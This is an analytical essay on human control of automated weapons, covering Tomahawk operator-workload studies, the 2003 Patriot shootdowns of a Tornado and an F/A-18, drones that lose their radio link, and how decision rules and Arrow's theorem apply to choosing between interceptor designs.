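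For the empirical investigation, Cummings built a simulated controller's station with two screens, which showed the missiles and targets on a map and a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. In one experiment, 42 US Navy personnel controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles while also doing secondary tasks. The researchers measured performance in three ways, and also measured the operators' situation awareness and the share of time they were busy. Performance on all three measures and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The researchers suggested treating 70% busy time as the point beyond which performance drops sharply.

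The experimenters tested operators' awareness by sending them questions through a chat window, because Navy ships already used chat to communicate. Some operators became so absorbed in the chat that they neglected the missiles, according to an abstract in the Humans and Automation Laboratory's *HAL Reports*.

Designers could learn from the experiments when an operator had too much to do, but not whether an operator with enough time would use it to think about the people at the target, since someone can score well on every measure and still redirect missiles thoughtlessly. The experiments also exposed a conflict between preventing mistakes and preserving a sense of responsibility. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share. But if one person cannot handle 16 missiles, adding a second operator would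 make mistakes less likely while possibly weakening each one's sense of responsibility. She acknowledges that nobody clearly understands how sharing a computer interface affects *moral* responsibility, so the workload results seem to me the better guide.

The Navy chose the in-flight communications link, and Druce, Grebe and Brewer (2018) report in *Tomahawk Fleet Experimentation, Systems Engineering, and Delivering Capability to the Fleet* that the missile entered service with it in 2004. Their laboratory then helped the Navy explore the new features through test flights and fleet experiments. Cummings's experiments were under way by 2004, but her case study came out in 2006. It is good evidence that engineers can apply value sensitive design to a weapon, but it provides little evidence that the method changed the missile.

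The conflict was sharper in a related experiment, in which one operator managed four simulated drones with increasing levels of automated help. At the highest level, the system carried out its plan unless the operator objected. This level gave the best results on several measures, but it also led to drones destroying more friendly targets.

### Patriot

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, as in design A of the interceptor. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, as in design B. Commanders therefore choose between the two designs by switching modes.

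John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains the origin of its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017). A contractor's engineer told him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed little human involvement because it had one desperate job and few ambiguous objects to deal with. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode.

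The choice of mode affected two groups. Soldiers on the ground needed protection from missiles that arrived too fast for anyone to work through each step of an interception. Aircrews needed someone to check that an approaching object was a missile. Both needs are matters of human welfare, but each was better met by a different mode. Human judgement mattered mainly as a way to protect the aircrews, though people who think a human should decide before anyone is killed would also value it for its own sake.

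In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that the Army was overconfident after the war. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems with automation, but the Army still reduced crews' training and experience. It relied on the automatic mode again in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The panel thought this design suited heavy missile attacks.

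Iraq made no such attack. Nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged all nine, and none caused damage or deaths. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

#### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired to defend themselves. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found many contributory factors:

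- The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have replied to Patriot's electronic query, had a fault that its crew did not know about.
- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world. The inquiry thought it should have been narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.
- The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
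- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it worked without its normal connection to headquarters, which left the crew more dependent on the machine. They had about a minute to decide. Cummings, citing an Army document, says operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, but the inquiry is the better source for this incident. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting might have killed them if the object had been a missile.

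The term "human error" describes this case poorly. Months or years earlier, engineers and officers had chosen the classification criteria that determined what the crew saw and the training that determined how they reacted to it.

#### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before anyone fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Hawley describes how this arrangement failed when electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," apparently meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire. When the interceptor switched on its own seeker, it found a US Navy F/A-18 and shot it down, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

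The commanders had tried to add human judgement without changing the mode, so their safeguard depended on an officer remembering, under pressure, that a routine order now had a different effect. Designers who want a person to make the final decision must make it obvious which action is that decision.

#### How often would the machine have to be right?

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's eleven engagements. If that proportion were typical, an object that the system classified as hostile would be a real missile with probability *p* = 9/11, or about 0.82. The interceptor's condition for firing, *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*), is equivalent to *F*/*M* < *p*/(1 − *p*), which here is 9/2. Firing at every such object would therefore be the better policy only if shooting down a friendly aircraft were less than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through.

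Eleven engagements are far too few to establish an error rate, but the calculation shows why the setting matters. If Iraq had fired ninety missiles and the system had made the same two mistakes, the limit would have been 45 instead of 4.5. A setting that makes sense under heavy attack can be reckless to use when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board similarly pointed out that with some 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, there may have been millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft, so even very rare failures could kill someone.

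#### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much, either ignoring evidence against it or not looking for any. Cummings cites an experiment in which 39 of 40 participants followed incorrect automated advice, although they had contrary evidence and the means to check. In another experiment, people in a flight simulator who had to justify their decisions showed less automation bias and performed better overall. Accountability can therefore improve an operator's judgement as well as assign blame afterwards, provided the operator has time to check the computer's answer and other information to check it against.

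Hawley says investigators identified over-reliance on automation as a major contributor to the Patriot shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the system because the Army had taught them to, and they had little contrary evidence to ignore, because the aircraft did not answer the electronic query and the battery lacked its normal data link. Calling this "bias" can therefore wrongly suggest a fault in the operators' minds. In the F/A-18 case, the officer seems to have misunderstood or forgotten what the machine would do, which is a different failure from believing its advice too readily.

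Long periods of quiet make checking even harder. An Army general asked Hawley's organisation how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at supervising a machine that is nearly always right, and that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. US rules required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience people considered this requirement met if someone was sitting at the controls.

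#### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which blame lands on a person who had little real control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisations behind it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to designs that suddenly hand a person a decision without enough time or information to make it.

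The Patriot cases fit the idea unevenly. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the crew and that nobody faced charges or discipline, so the crew did not become scapegoats. But the US military's public explanation concentrated on the Tornado's faulty equipment, which could still draw attention away from the military's own choices. The British inquiry also criticised the classification criteria, the rules for firing and the training.

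The F/A-18 case is closer to what Elish describes. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging in hindsight. The officer did have some control, since operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight. Whether blame was fair depends on how clear the evidence was in those few seconds, which is hard to judge for someone who already knows the target was an F/A-18. In *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

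A design can weaken an operator's sense of responsibility without strengthening anyone else's, and an inquiry may still hold the operator to account. In a simulated oversight experiment, 274 people supervised an autonomous drone in ten critical situations, and an AI system left them with six, four, two or only one possible action. Those with only one felt less morally responsible if the drone crashed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible.

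#### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of combat, and that luckily there were no more missiles to shoot at. The restriction was still in place when he wrote in 2017.

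The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control and better identification equipment and communications. The Army taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight to the decision to fire. Hawley approves of these changes but says training remained too short and similar errors still occurred in tests.

More human involvement does not guarantee better judgement, and giving people the final decision protects aircrews only if they also get the time and information to make it well. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was descending towards them, though it was climbing. Cummings blames a display that did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so controllers had to work it out during combat. Task & Purpose reports that in December 2024 the crew of the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two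 American jets returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles, destroyed one and nearly hit the other.

### Drones that lose their radio link

Many of the small attack drones in Ukraine carry a camera, and a pilot steers them over a radio link. Both armies jam these links, and hills or buildings can block them. A designer therefore has to decide whether a drone that loses its signal breaks off the attack or finishes it by itself. Some drones have software that can finish the attack by following an object the pilot has marked in the video and steering the drone towards it.

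Evidence about these drones is much weaker than evidence about Patriot, where investigators had wreckage, flight data and witnesses. The jamming and the use of some drones with this kind of software in combat are well established, but it is much less certain how many there are, how often they finish an attack without a link and how often they hit the wrong thing. Claims about their success come largely from companies that sell the software and armed forces that use it, and both have reasons to present it favourably. Even an accurate hit rate would not show who was hit, because a drone that follows a van and strikes it scores a hit whether the van contains soldiers or a family.

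The word "autonomous" also covers very different machines. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum from machines that carry out a human's moral decision to machines that make moral decisions themselves. They put a guided torpedo near the first end, because people chose its target before launch. An uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is much closer to the other end. A drone that keeps following the vehicle its pilot marked resembles the torpedo, and it is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person selected the target. A drone that loses contact and then searches for a new target would be an autonomous weapon. A manufacturer's description of a drone as "AI-powered" does not show which kind it is.

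The reason to finish the attack is to protect one's own side. If a drone gives up whenever the enemy jams it, the armoured vehicle it was chasing may go on to kill soldiers or civilians. The army may also have to send another drone, whose pilot has to move closer to the front to get a better signal. But if the jammed drone continues, the pilot can no longer see the target or stop the attack, even if a soldier surrenders or the vehicle drives into a crowded street.

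A defender of these drones can reply that nobody can recall an artillery shell either, and armies have long accepted that. The older Tomahawk also could not be recalled after launch. The comparison is partly convincing, especially if the drone loses its link two seconds before impact and is more accurate than the shell, but less so if the drone flies on for several minutes. A shell lands near the place its crew chose, whereas a drone that follows a vehicle can explode somewhere its pilot never considered. The time between the last human look and the impact therefore matters more than the loss of the link itself.

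Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from "realtime control", which they exercise as it happens, and recommend using both. Prior control allows more time for thought but relies on older information. Jamming removes realtime control, so the pilot's earlier decision has to cover everything that may happen afterwards. A designer could limit how long a drone may continue alone or where it may go, but each limit would let some real threats escape.

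Some military writers think that a side could lose a war by insisting on human control. In War Room, a US Army War College publication, Christopher Korpela and Michael Saxon argue that human-controlled machines may lose to faster autonomous ones, and that people who depend on the human-controlled machines for protection may die as a result. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, but they consider it likely. Their argument is about speed, whereas a pilot whose signal is jammed may have plenty of time to decide but no way to send the decision to the weapon. Korpela and Saxon would remove humans from lethal decisions only when a country faces destruction by a regime that violates people's rights. Many Ukrainians could reasonably say that their country meets this condition. But each government judges for itself whether it faces such an emergency, and an attacker can make the same claim.

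Developers who install the software have made it possible to prioritize protecting their own side over being able to call off a strike, at least for the last part of the flight. No one knows whether this has saved more people than it has endangered. Investigators would need to know what each drone hit after losing its link, how long it had flown alone, and whether a pilot with a working link would have called off the strike.

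## Scoring and ranking designs by several values

When values favour different designs, as they did for Patriot and the drones, engineers can use formal methods to weigh those values openly. They score each design on each value and apply a rule that turns the scores into a choice. The common rules are cost-benefit analysis, weighted scoring, maximin, minimum thresholds and strict priority. These rules often select different designs from the same scores. A ministry could justify any of the three interceptor designs from a single set of scores by choosing a suitable rule.

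### Scores for the interceptor

Design A waits for an operator's approval, B fires unless the operator vetoes the shot, and C fires by itself within preset limits. Suppose the designers give these scores out of ten, where higher is better:

| Design | Human welfare | Accountability | Operator's personal autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 2 |

C ranks first for welfare because it stops the most rockets when many arrive together. B stops slightly fewer because operators sometimes veto good shots, and A lets many through while it waits for approval. The Patriot shootdowns are a reason to dispute this order. If rockets are rare and many airliners are flying, A may protect people best.

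A comes first for accountability because a named person approved every shot. C comes second because a named commander chose the limits and had time to think about them. B comes last because an operator who did not veto a shot may have agreed with the machine, frozen or been looking at another alarm, and an inquiry may blame the operator anyway. Someone could still rank B above C because B's operator could at least have stopped the shot.

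B ranks above A for operator autonomy, even though A gives operators the most decisions. A requires them to decide about every object, and under pressure those decisions can become reflexive. B lets them step in when they have a reason to, and C leaves them nothing to decide. Anyone who thinks autonomy means having the last word would put A first.

The scores are even easier to dispute than the rankings. In a handbook chapter summarised by the Delft Design for Values Institute, Peter Kroes and Ibo van de Poel argue that nobody can measure moral values objectively, because values lack the network of well-tested theories that supports measurement in physics. They think the scores need not be arbitrary, since technical codes and standards can help people agree on a reasonable way to measure a value. But it is hard to imagine a standard that would give an operator's personal autonomy an 8 rather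 than a 7.

### Cost-benefit analysis

In a cost-benefit analysis, analysts convert every good and bad effect of a design into money and add up the amounts. They would normally price expected deaths and ruined homes, but pricing points is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the ministry values a point of welfare at $20 million and a point of either other value at $10 million. The benefits are then $230 million for A, $250 million for B and $240 million for C. If A and B each cost $100 million and C costs $92 million, B has the largest net benefit, at $150 million against C's $148 million, but C has the highest net benefit per dollar spent. If benefits only have to exceed costs, all three designs pass. The ministry still has to choose among these criteria after it has priced everything.

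The method assumes that money can measure every value, and that a large enough gain in one value can always make up for a loss in another. The main objection is that the prices are unreliable. Accountability has no market price, so analysts must ask people what they would pay for it. People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Families living where the interceptor's debris falls might offer little to avoid the risk, especially if they are poor, but demand a lot to accept it. Which question analysts should ask depends on whether the families have a right not to bear the risk, and analysts cannot determine that from prices.

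Analysts also discount future effects, because a dollar today can earn interest. At a discount rate of 3% a year, losing an airliner in twenty years counts about 55% as much as losing one today, and at 7% it counts about 26% as much. Weapons can stay in service for decades, so the choice of rate can decide the result. Some critics think that anyone who puts a price on certain values misunderstands them, just as someone who would betray a friend for enough money misunderstands friendship.

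### Weighted scoring

Weighted scoring avoids money. The designers give each value a weight, with the weights adding up to one, then multiply each score by its weight and add the results:

*V*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*) + *w*₃*v*₃(*x*)

Here *v*₁(*x*), *v*₂(*x*) and *v*₃(*x*) are design *x*'s scores for welfare, accountability and autonomy. Three sets of weights produce three different winners:

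| Weights for welfare, accountability and autonomy | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 6.33 | 6.00 | 5.33 | A |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5.75 | 6.25 | 6.00 | B |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 5.70 | 5.90 | 6.80 | C |

The weights determine how much a design must gain on one value to make up for doing less well on another. If welfare has a weight of 0.5 and accountability has a weight of 0.25, one point of welfare makes up for two points of accountability. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this a value trade-off and describes twelve mistakes that people often make when setting one.

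The method assumes that the rate at which one value can be traded for another stays the same along the whole scale. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, give a product's strength as an example of where this assumption fails. Below a certain strength the product will fail, and no saving in cost can compensate. Likewise, an interceptor that misses nearly every rocket is not worth having, however easy it is to find out who approved each shot.

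The main objection is that people tend to state weights without considering the range of outcomes. If the designs differ by only one expected death in a century, welfare should have little influence on the choice, even for someone who cares about welfare most. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on this principle. When participants rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. So a general who says welfare is "twice as important" as accountability has not yet given the designers a usable weight.

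Weighted scoring also depends on the distances between scores. If the designers change the welfare scores from 4, 7 and 8 to 3, 8 and 9, C is still best for welfare and A worst. But with equal weights, the totals change from 19, 18 and 16 to 18, 19 and 17, so B wins instead of A. Jacobs and colleagues give an example in which engineers score three concepts on yield, safety, controllability and revenue. With scores out of five, one concept beats its closest rival 14 to 13. If the engineers instead give three points to the best concept on each criterion, two to the middle one and one to the worst, the rival wins 9 to 8. The designers of the interceptor have reasons for ranking the designs as they do on each value, but those reasons do not justify welfare scores of 4, 7 and 8 over 3, 8 and 9.

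### Maximin and minimum thresholds

Under maximin, designers choose the design whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so A wins. Maximin suits people who want to avoid doing very badly on any value, and it needs no weights. But it assumes that scores are comparable across values, so someone has to judge that A's poor protection of the town is less bad than B's poor accountability.

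The usual objection to maximin is that it uses only each design's worst score. Suppose engineers changed A so that its accountability and autonomy scores both rose to 10, but its welfare score fell from 4 to 3.9. Maximin would still rank the old version higher, however large the gains in the other two values.

Designers can also set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets every minimum. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing". Designers don't have to compare one value with another, only decide what is good enough for each. A minimum of 5 on every value rejects all three designs, because A fails on welfare, B on accountability and C on autonomy. A minimum of 4 leaves only A. A minimum of 3 leaves A and B, and the designers then need another rule to choose between them.

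The main difficulty is justifying the minimum. The law of war can supply some limits, but not numerical ones. A minimum can also make a tiny difference decisive. If it were 4, the improved version of A would fail because of its score of 3.9, while the old version would pass. If every design fails, the designers can look for a better one, build nothing or lower the minimum. A ministry that has already promised the town an interceptor will be tempted to lower it.

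Thresholds are more useful as a first step. The designers could first reject any design that scores below 3 on any value, which removes C. They could then weigh A against B. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, they would choose B.

### Strict priority

Under strict priority, designers rank the values and choose the design that does best on the first, using the others only to break ties. Decision theorists call this rule "lexicographic" because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The ministry builds C if welfare comes first, A if accountability comes first, and B if the operator's autonomy comes first.

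This rule requires only ranking the designs under each value. But if welfare comes first, C's one-point lead would place it above B even if C's accountability were zero. Exact ties are rare, so the lower values would hardly ever affect the choice. Morton, an operational researcher at the London School of Economics, notes that people often use such rules without realising it, because they then don't have to make trade-offs. That explains the rule's popularity but does not justify it, though some philosophers give moral reasons for treating particular values this way.

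### When majorities form a cycle

A designer who distrusts the numbers might use only the orders and let the majority of values decide between each pair of designs. From best to worst, the orders are:

- Human welfare: C, B, A.
- Accountability: A, C, B.
- Operator's personal autonomy: B, A, C.

Design B is better than A on welfare and autonomy, A is better than C on accountability and autonomy, and C is better than B on welfare and accountability. So whichever design the ministry builds, another is better on two of the three values.

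The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785. A cycle lets whoever sets the order of comparison control the result, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes as path dependence. If the ministry compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, it ends up with C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with A and C leads to B.

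In this case the cycle depends on a disputed judgement. If the designers decided that A was better than B for the operator's autonomy, A would beat both other designs and the cycle would disappear.

Cycles also occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) examined the results of testing 23 language models in 57 subjects. In formal logic, one model was the most accurate, another was the fastest and a third gave the shortest answers, and the majority comparisons between them formed a cycle. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They were searching many combinations of measures for cycles, so the result shows that cycles are easy to find but doesn't show that a typical comparison contains one.

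### Arrow's theorem

The cycle might seem to be a fault of majority voting, which another method could avoid. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow, then still a graduate student, showed that the problem is much more general. His theorem concerns voters ranking options, but it also applies when values take the place of voters and designs take the place of options. It has five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works whatever order the designs have under each value. Three designs can come in 13 different orders, including ties, so with three values there are 13³, or 2,197, combinations.
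- *Ordering*: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if one design is better than another by every value, it ranks higher overall.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single value whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the overall ranking of two designs depends only on how those two compare under each value, and not on any third design.

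If there are at least three designs and at least two values, no procedure that uses only the orders can meet all five conditions.

A short argument shows why this is true of procedures that treat all values alike and all designs alike. Because of independence, the ranking of any two designs can depend only on how many values favour each. For the interceptor, every pair splits two to one. Always ranking the design favoured by two values higher produces a cycle, and always ranking the other design higher reverses that cycle. The only other possibility is to call every two-to-one split a tie. But suppose the orders, from best to worst, were A, B, C for welfare; B, A, C for accountability; and A, C, B for autonomy. A would tie with B, and B with C, so A would have to tie with C. Yet A is better than C by all three values, so weak Pareto requires A to rank higher. Arrow's proof also covers procedures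 that treat the values unequally.

Giving up the ordering condition does not help much. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that keeping the other conditions leads to a cycle through all the options, which leaves no overall ranking. Strict priority gives up non-dictatorship. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, other people's preferences can still matter under Arrow's "dictator", but only when the dictator is indifferent. Under strict priority, lower values likewise matter only when the higher values are tied.

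The Borda count does not satisfy independence. With three designs, it gives a design three points for each value by which it ranks first, two for each second place and one for each third place. A, B and C all get six points. Suppose someone then proposes design D, a version of A with a worse radar, which scores 1 for welfare, 5 for accountability and 5 for autonomy. D is worse than A by every value, so nobody would build it. But with four designs, a first place earns four points, a second place three, and so on, so A gets nine points while B and C get eight each. A contractor who wanted to sell A could therefore break the tie in A's favour by submitting D as well.

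In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) show that engineers' pairwise comparison charts give the same results as the Borda count. They accept that losing independence is devastating in theory but doubt that it matters as much in practice. Gordienko and colleagues' results suggest that it can matter in practice. When they ranked language models by average position, which is equivalent to a Borda count, adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

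Designers can also do without an unrestricted domain if the orders fit a certain pattern. The three designs can be lined up by how much the machine does alone, as A, B, C. Welfare improves along this line, while the operator's autonomy peaks at B and then falls. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority comparison always gives a proper ranking if the number of voters is odd and each has a single peak along the same line. Accountability breaks the pattern because B, the middle design, is the worst. If the designers decided that the veto made B more accountable than C, the pattern would hold and the majority ranking would be B, A, C, but wanting a neat ranking would be a bad reason to decide that. Gordienko and colleagues found single peaks in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they tested. The pattern is common enough to be worth checking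 for, but designers cannot count on it.

### Does the theorem apply to design?

Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, argue that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering design. According to Jacobs and colleagues, Scott and Antonsson consider Arrow's conditions unreasonable when designers are combining measures of performance rather than people's preferences. The philosopher Maarten Franssen replied in 2005 that the two problems have the same structure and that the conditions are reasonable for design if interpreted correctly. An engineer who wants a method for every project cannot know in advance how the designs will compare under each value. A choice between designs A and B also should not depend on whether someone has proposed D.

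Engineers who need only the best design, not a complete ranking, face a similar problem, because economists have proved a very similar theorem for procedures that only choose a winner. Franssen also answers the objection that values differ in importance, whereas voters usually count equally, by counting a more important value several times. If welfare gets two votes and the other values one each, B beats A by three votes to one, C beats B by three to one, and A ties with C. This is still inconsistent, because if A is as good as C and C is better than B, A should be better than B. Weights of 0.6 for welfare and 0.3 and 0.1 for the other values do give a consistent ranking, but only because welfare outvotes the other two together and so becomes a dictator.

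Jacobs and colleagues add that the theorem can affect a design team in two ways, because the team has to combine both its members' preferences and each design's performance on different criteria. Hazelrigg argued in 1996 that the theorem is of great importance for engineering. He was thinking of customers' preferences, while Scott and Antonsson were thinking of performance, so their dispute was partly about different problems.

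### What designers would have to measure

The economist Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that orders alone contain too little information for good social choices, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Better measurement of each value by itself may not be enough, though. An interval scale, such as Celsius, shows how large the differences are but has no true zero. Jacobs and colleagues report that the impossibility remains even if designers can measure every value on an interval scale, as long as they cannot compare one value with another. Three kinds of information would avoid it:

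| What designers know | A rule they can use | Choice for the interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio scale for each value, with no negative scores | Multiply the scores | A |
| Common units | Add weighted scores | A at equal weights |
| Common levels | Maximin | A |

On a ratio scale, such as weight in kilograms, zero means none of the thing being measured. If the scores were on ratio scales, designers could multiply them, which gives 216 for A, 168 for B and 96 for C. Changing the units of one value would multiply all three products by the same number, so the order would stay the same and designers would not have to compare the values with each other. But it is unclear what zero accountability would be, or what welfare multiplied by accountability would measure. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that judgements about how good a design is can be put on a ratio scale.

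With common units, designers know how much accountability is worth one point of welfare. The zero points do not have to match, because adding ten to every accountability score raises all three totals equally, and A still wins at equal weights. The same change would distort the maximin comparison, because B's worst score would become 7 while A's stayed at 4. Maximin requires common levels, so that designers can say whether a 4 for welfare is as good as a 4 for accountability.

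Common levels also let designers rank designs by their middle grade, provided the scores are grades with a shared meaning. B's middle grade is 7, while A's and C's are both 6, so B wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method satisfies versions of all of Arrow's conditions when the number of judges is odd, but that a similar theorem applies if the judges may have very different standards for awarding grades.

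Wolfert (2026) argues in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* that a weighted sum is the only valid way to combine preferences, provided the scores share a unit and a zero point. To create both, he takes each design's score on a value, subtracts the average for all the designs under comparison, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. An average design then scores zero, and one standard deviation becomes the unit for every value.

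For the interceptor at equal weights, this procedure gives about 0.04 for A, 0.08 for B and −0.12 for C, so B wins, although A won with the original scores. Adding the useless design D changes the averages and spreads, and A then beats B by 0.49 to 0.24. Wolfert might accept this reversal, because he thinks preferences exist only in relation to the available options. That is plausible for tastes, but the amount of accountability worth giving up to save a life should not depend on whether someone has proposed a bad radar. Jacobs and colleagues object more generally that normalising scores only moves the problem of comparison to another step.

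### One case or a general rule

Jacobs and colleagues point out that Arrow's theorem rules out only a general procedure, so a ministry may still be able to make a reasonable choice between A, B and C. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in the 1980s that a moral criterion, unlike a person's preferences, which can change, allows only one possible order for a given set of options. She therefore saw no reason to demand a procedure that can handle every combination of orders.

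Other theorems, from 1976, apply to a single set of rankings. They replace independence with a condition called neutrality, which requires two pairs of designs to be ranked the same way if the same values favour the corresponding designs in each pair. Designers have good reason to reject this condition. Suppose that in both pairs one design is safer and the other more accountable, but the safer design saves one life in the first pair and hundreds in the second. Under neutrality, designers would have to rank both pairs the same way despite that difference.

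A ministry can therefore settle a single case by judgement, but it might look at the scores and then choose the rule that gives the answer it wanted. An official who prefers C can propose weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and one who prefers A can recommend maximin. The ministry could prevent this by fixing the rule before anyone scores the designs. The rule would then have to handle any orders the scores might produce, and Arrow's theorem applies to such a rule if it uses only orders. To avoid the theorem with a weighted sum, the ministry would also have to decide beforehand what a point of each value means and how many points of accountability are worth one point of welfare.

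## Whether some values are limits that may not be traded

A ministry that decides how many points of accountability are worth one point of welfare assumes that the two values may be traded. Many people think lawful conduct may not be traded against other values, and some think the same of human dignity. They would use these values to decide which designs the ministry may consider, rather than simply give them a large weight.

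The philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits "side constraints". They differ from strict priority, the rule of always picking the design that does best on the top value. A ministry that treats lawfulness as a limit must choose a lawful design, but it can compare the lawful designs on cost, welfare and other values. A side constraint also restricts each agent's own actions rather than requiring the agent to minimize total wrongdoing. If it forbids killing prisoners, an army may not kill one prisoner even to stop its enemy from killing five.

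### The argument from lives saved

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines could eventually follow the rules of war better than soldiers do. If he is right, limiting autonomous weapons could lead to more civilian deaths. A robot does not need to protect its own life, so it can wait for more evidence before firing. It does not panic or take revenge. It can quickly combine readings from many sensors, and it need not force new evidence to fit an expectation, a human habit that Arkin sees in the *Vincennes* disaster. A robot that recorded everything could also report crimes by the soldiers around it, who might then behave better.

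Much of Arkin's evidence concerns human failings. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about a tenth said they had mistreated non-combatants. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. These figures show much room for improvement, but they don't show that machines would do better. One software fault can cause the same mistake in thousands of weapons at once, which rarely happens among soldiers. Soldiers also sometimes refuse criminal orders. Arkin would program machines to refuse them too, but a government that planned a massacre could tell its engineers to remove that feature. He does not claim that existing machines are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they are.

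In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to unnecessary lethal risk. On his view, if a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a person can, a commander who sends the person does wrong. Strawser applied this duty to remotely piloted drones and granted that autonomous weapons raise objections of their own. The duty holds only if the safer means does not violate justice or make the world worse, so it cannot show that autonomous weapons are permissible. If they are, it gives commanders a strong reason to use them.

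In 2026 Arkin's claim is still a prediction. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a human supervisor. That record is little evidence of how well a machine would tell civilians from fighters in a city. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not yet on a wide scale. Peacetime tests are also limited evidence, because a real enemy will try to hack and deceive the weapon.

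The other side's evidence is weak too. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) contends that the most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of better outcomes for civilians. It gives no figures, and ordinary bombs or commanders' choice of targets may have caused the devastation. A proper test would compare civilian deaths from autonomous and human-controlled weapons in similar fighting, including weapons controlled by a remote operator with the same sensors. A remote operator is also out of danger and can wait before firing, so much of the benefit Arkin expects may not require an autonomous weapon.

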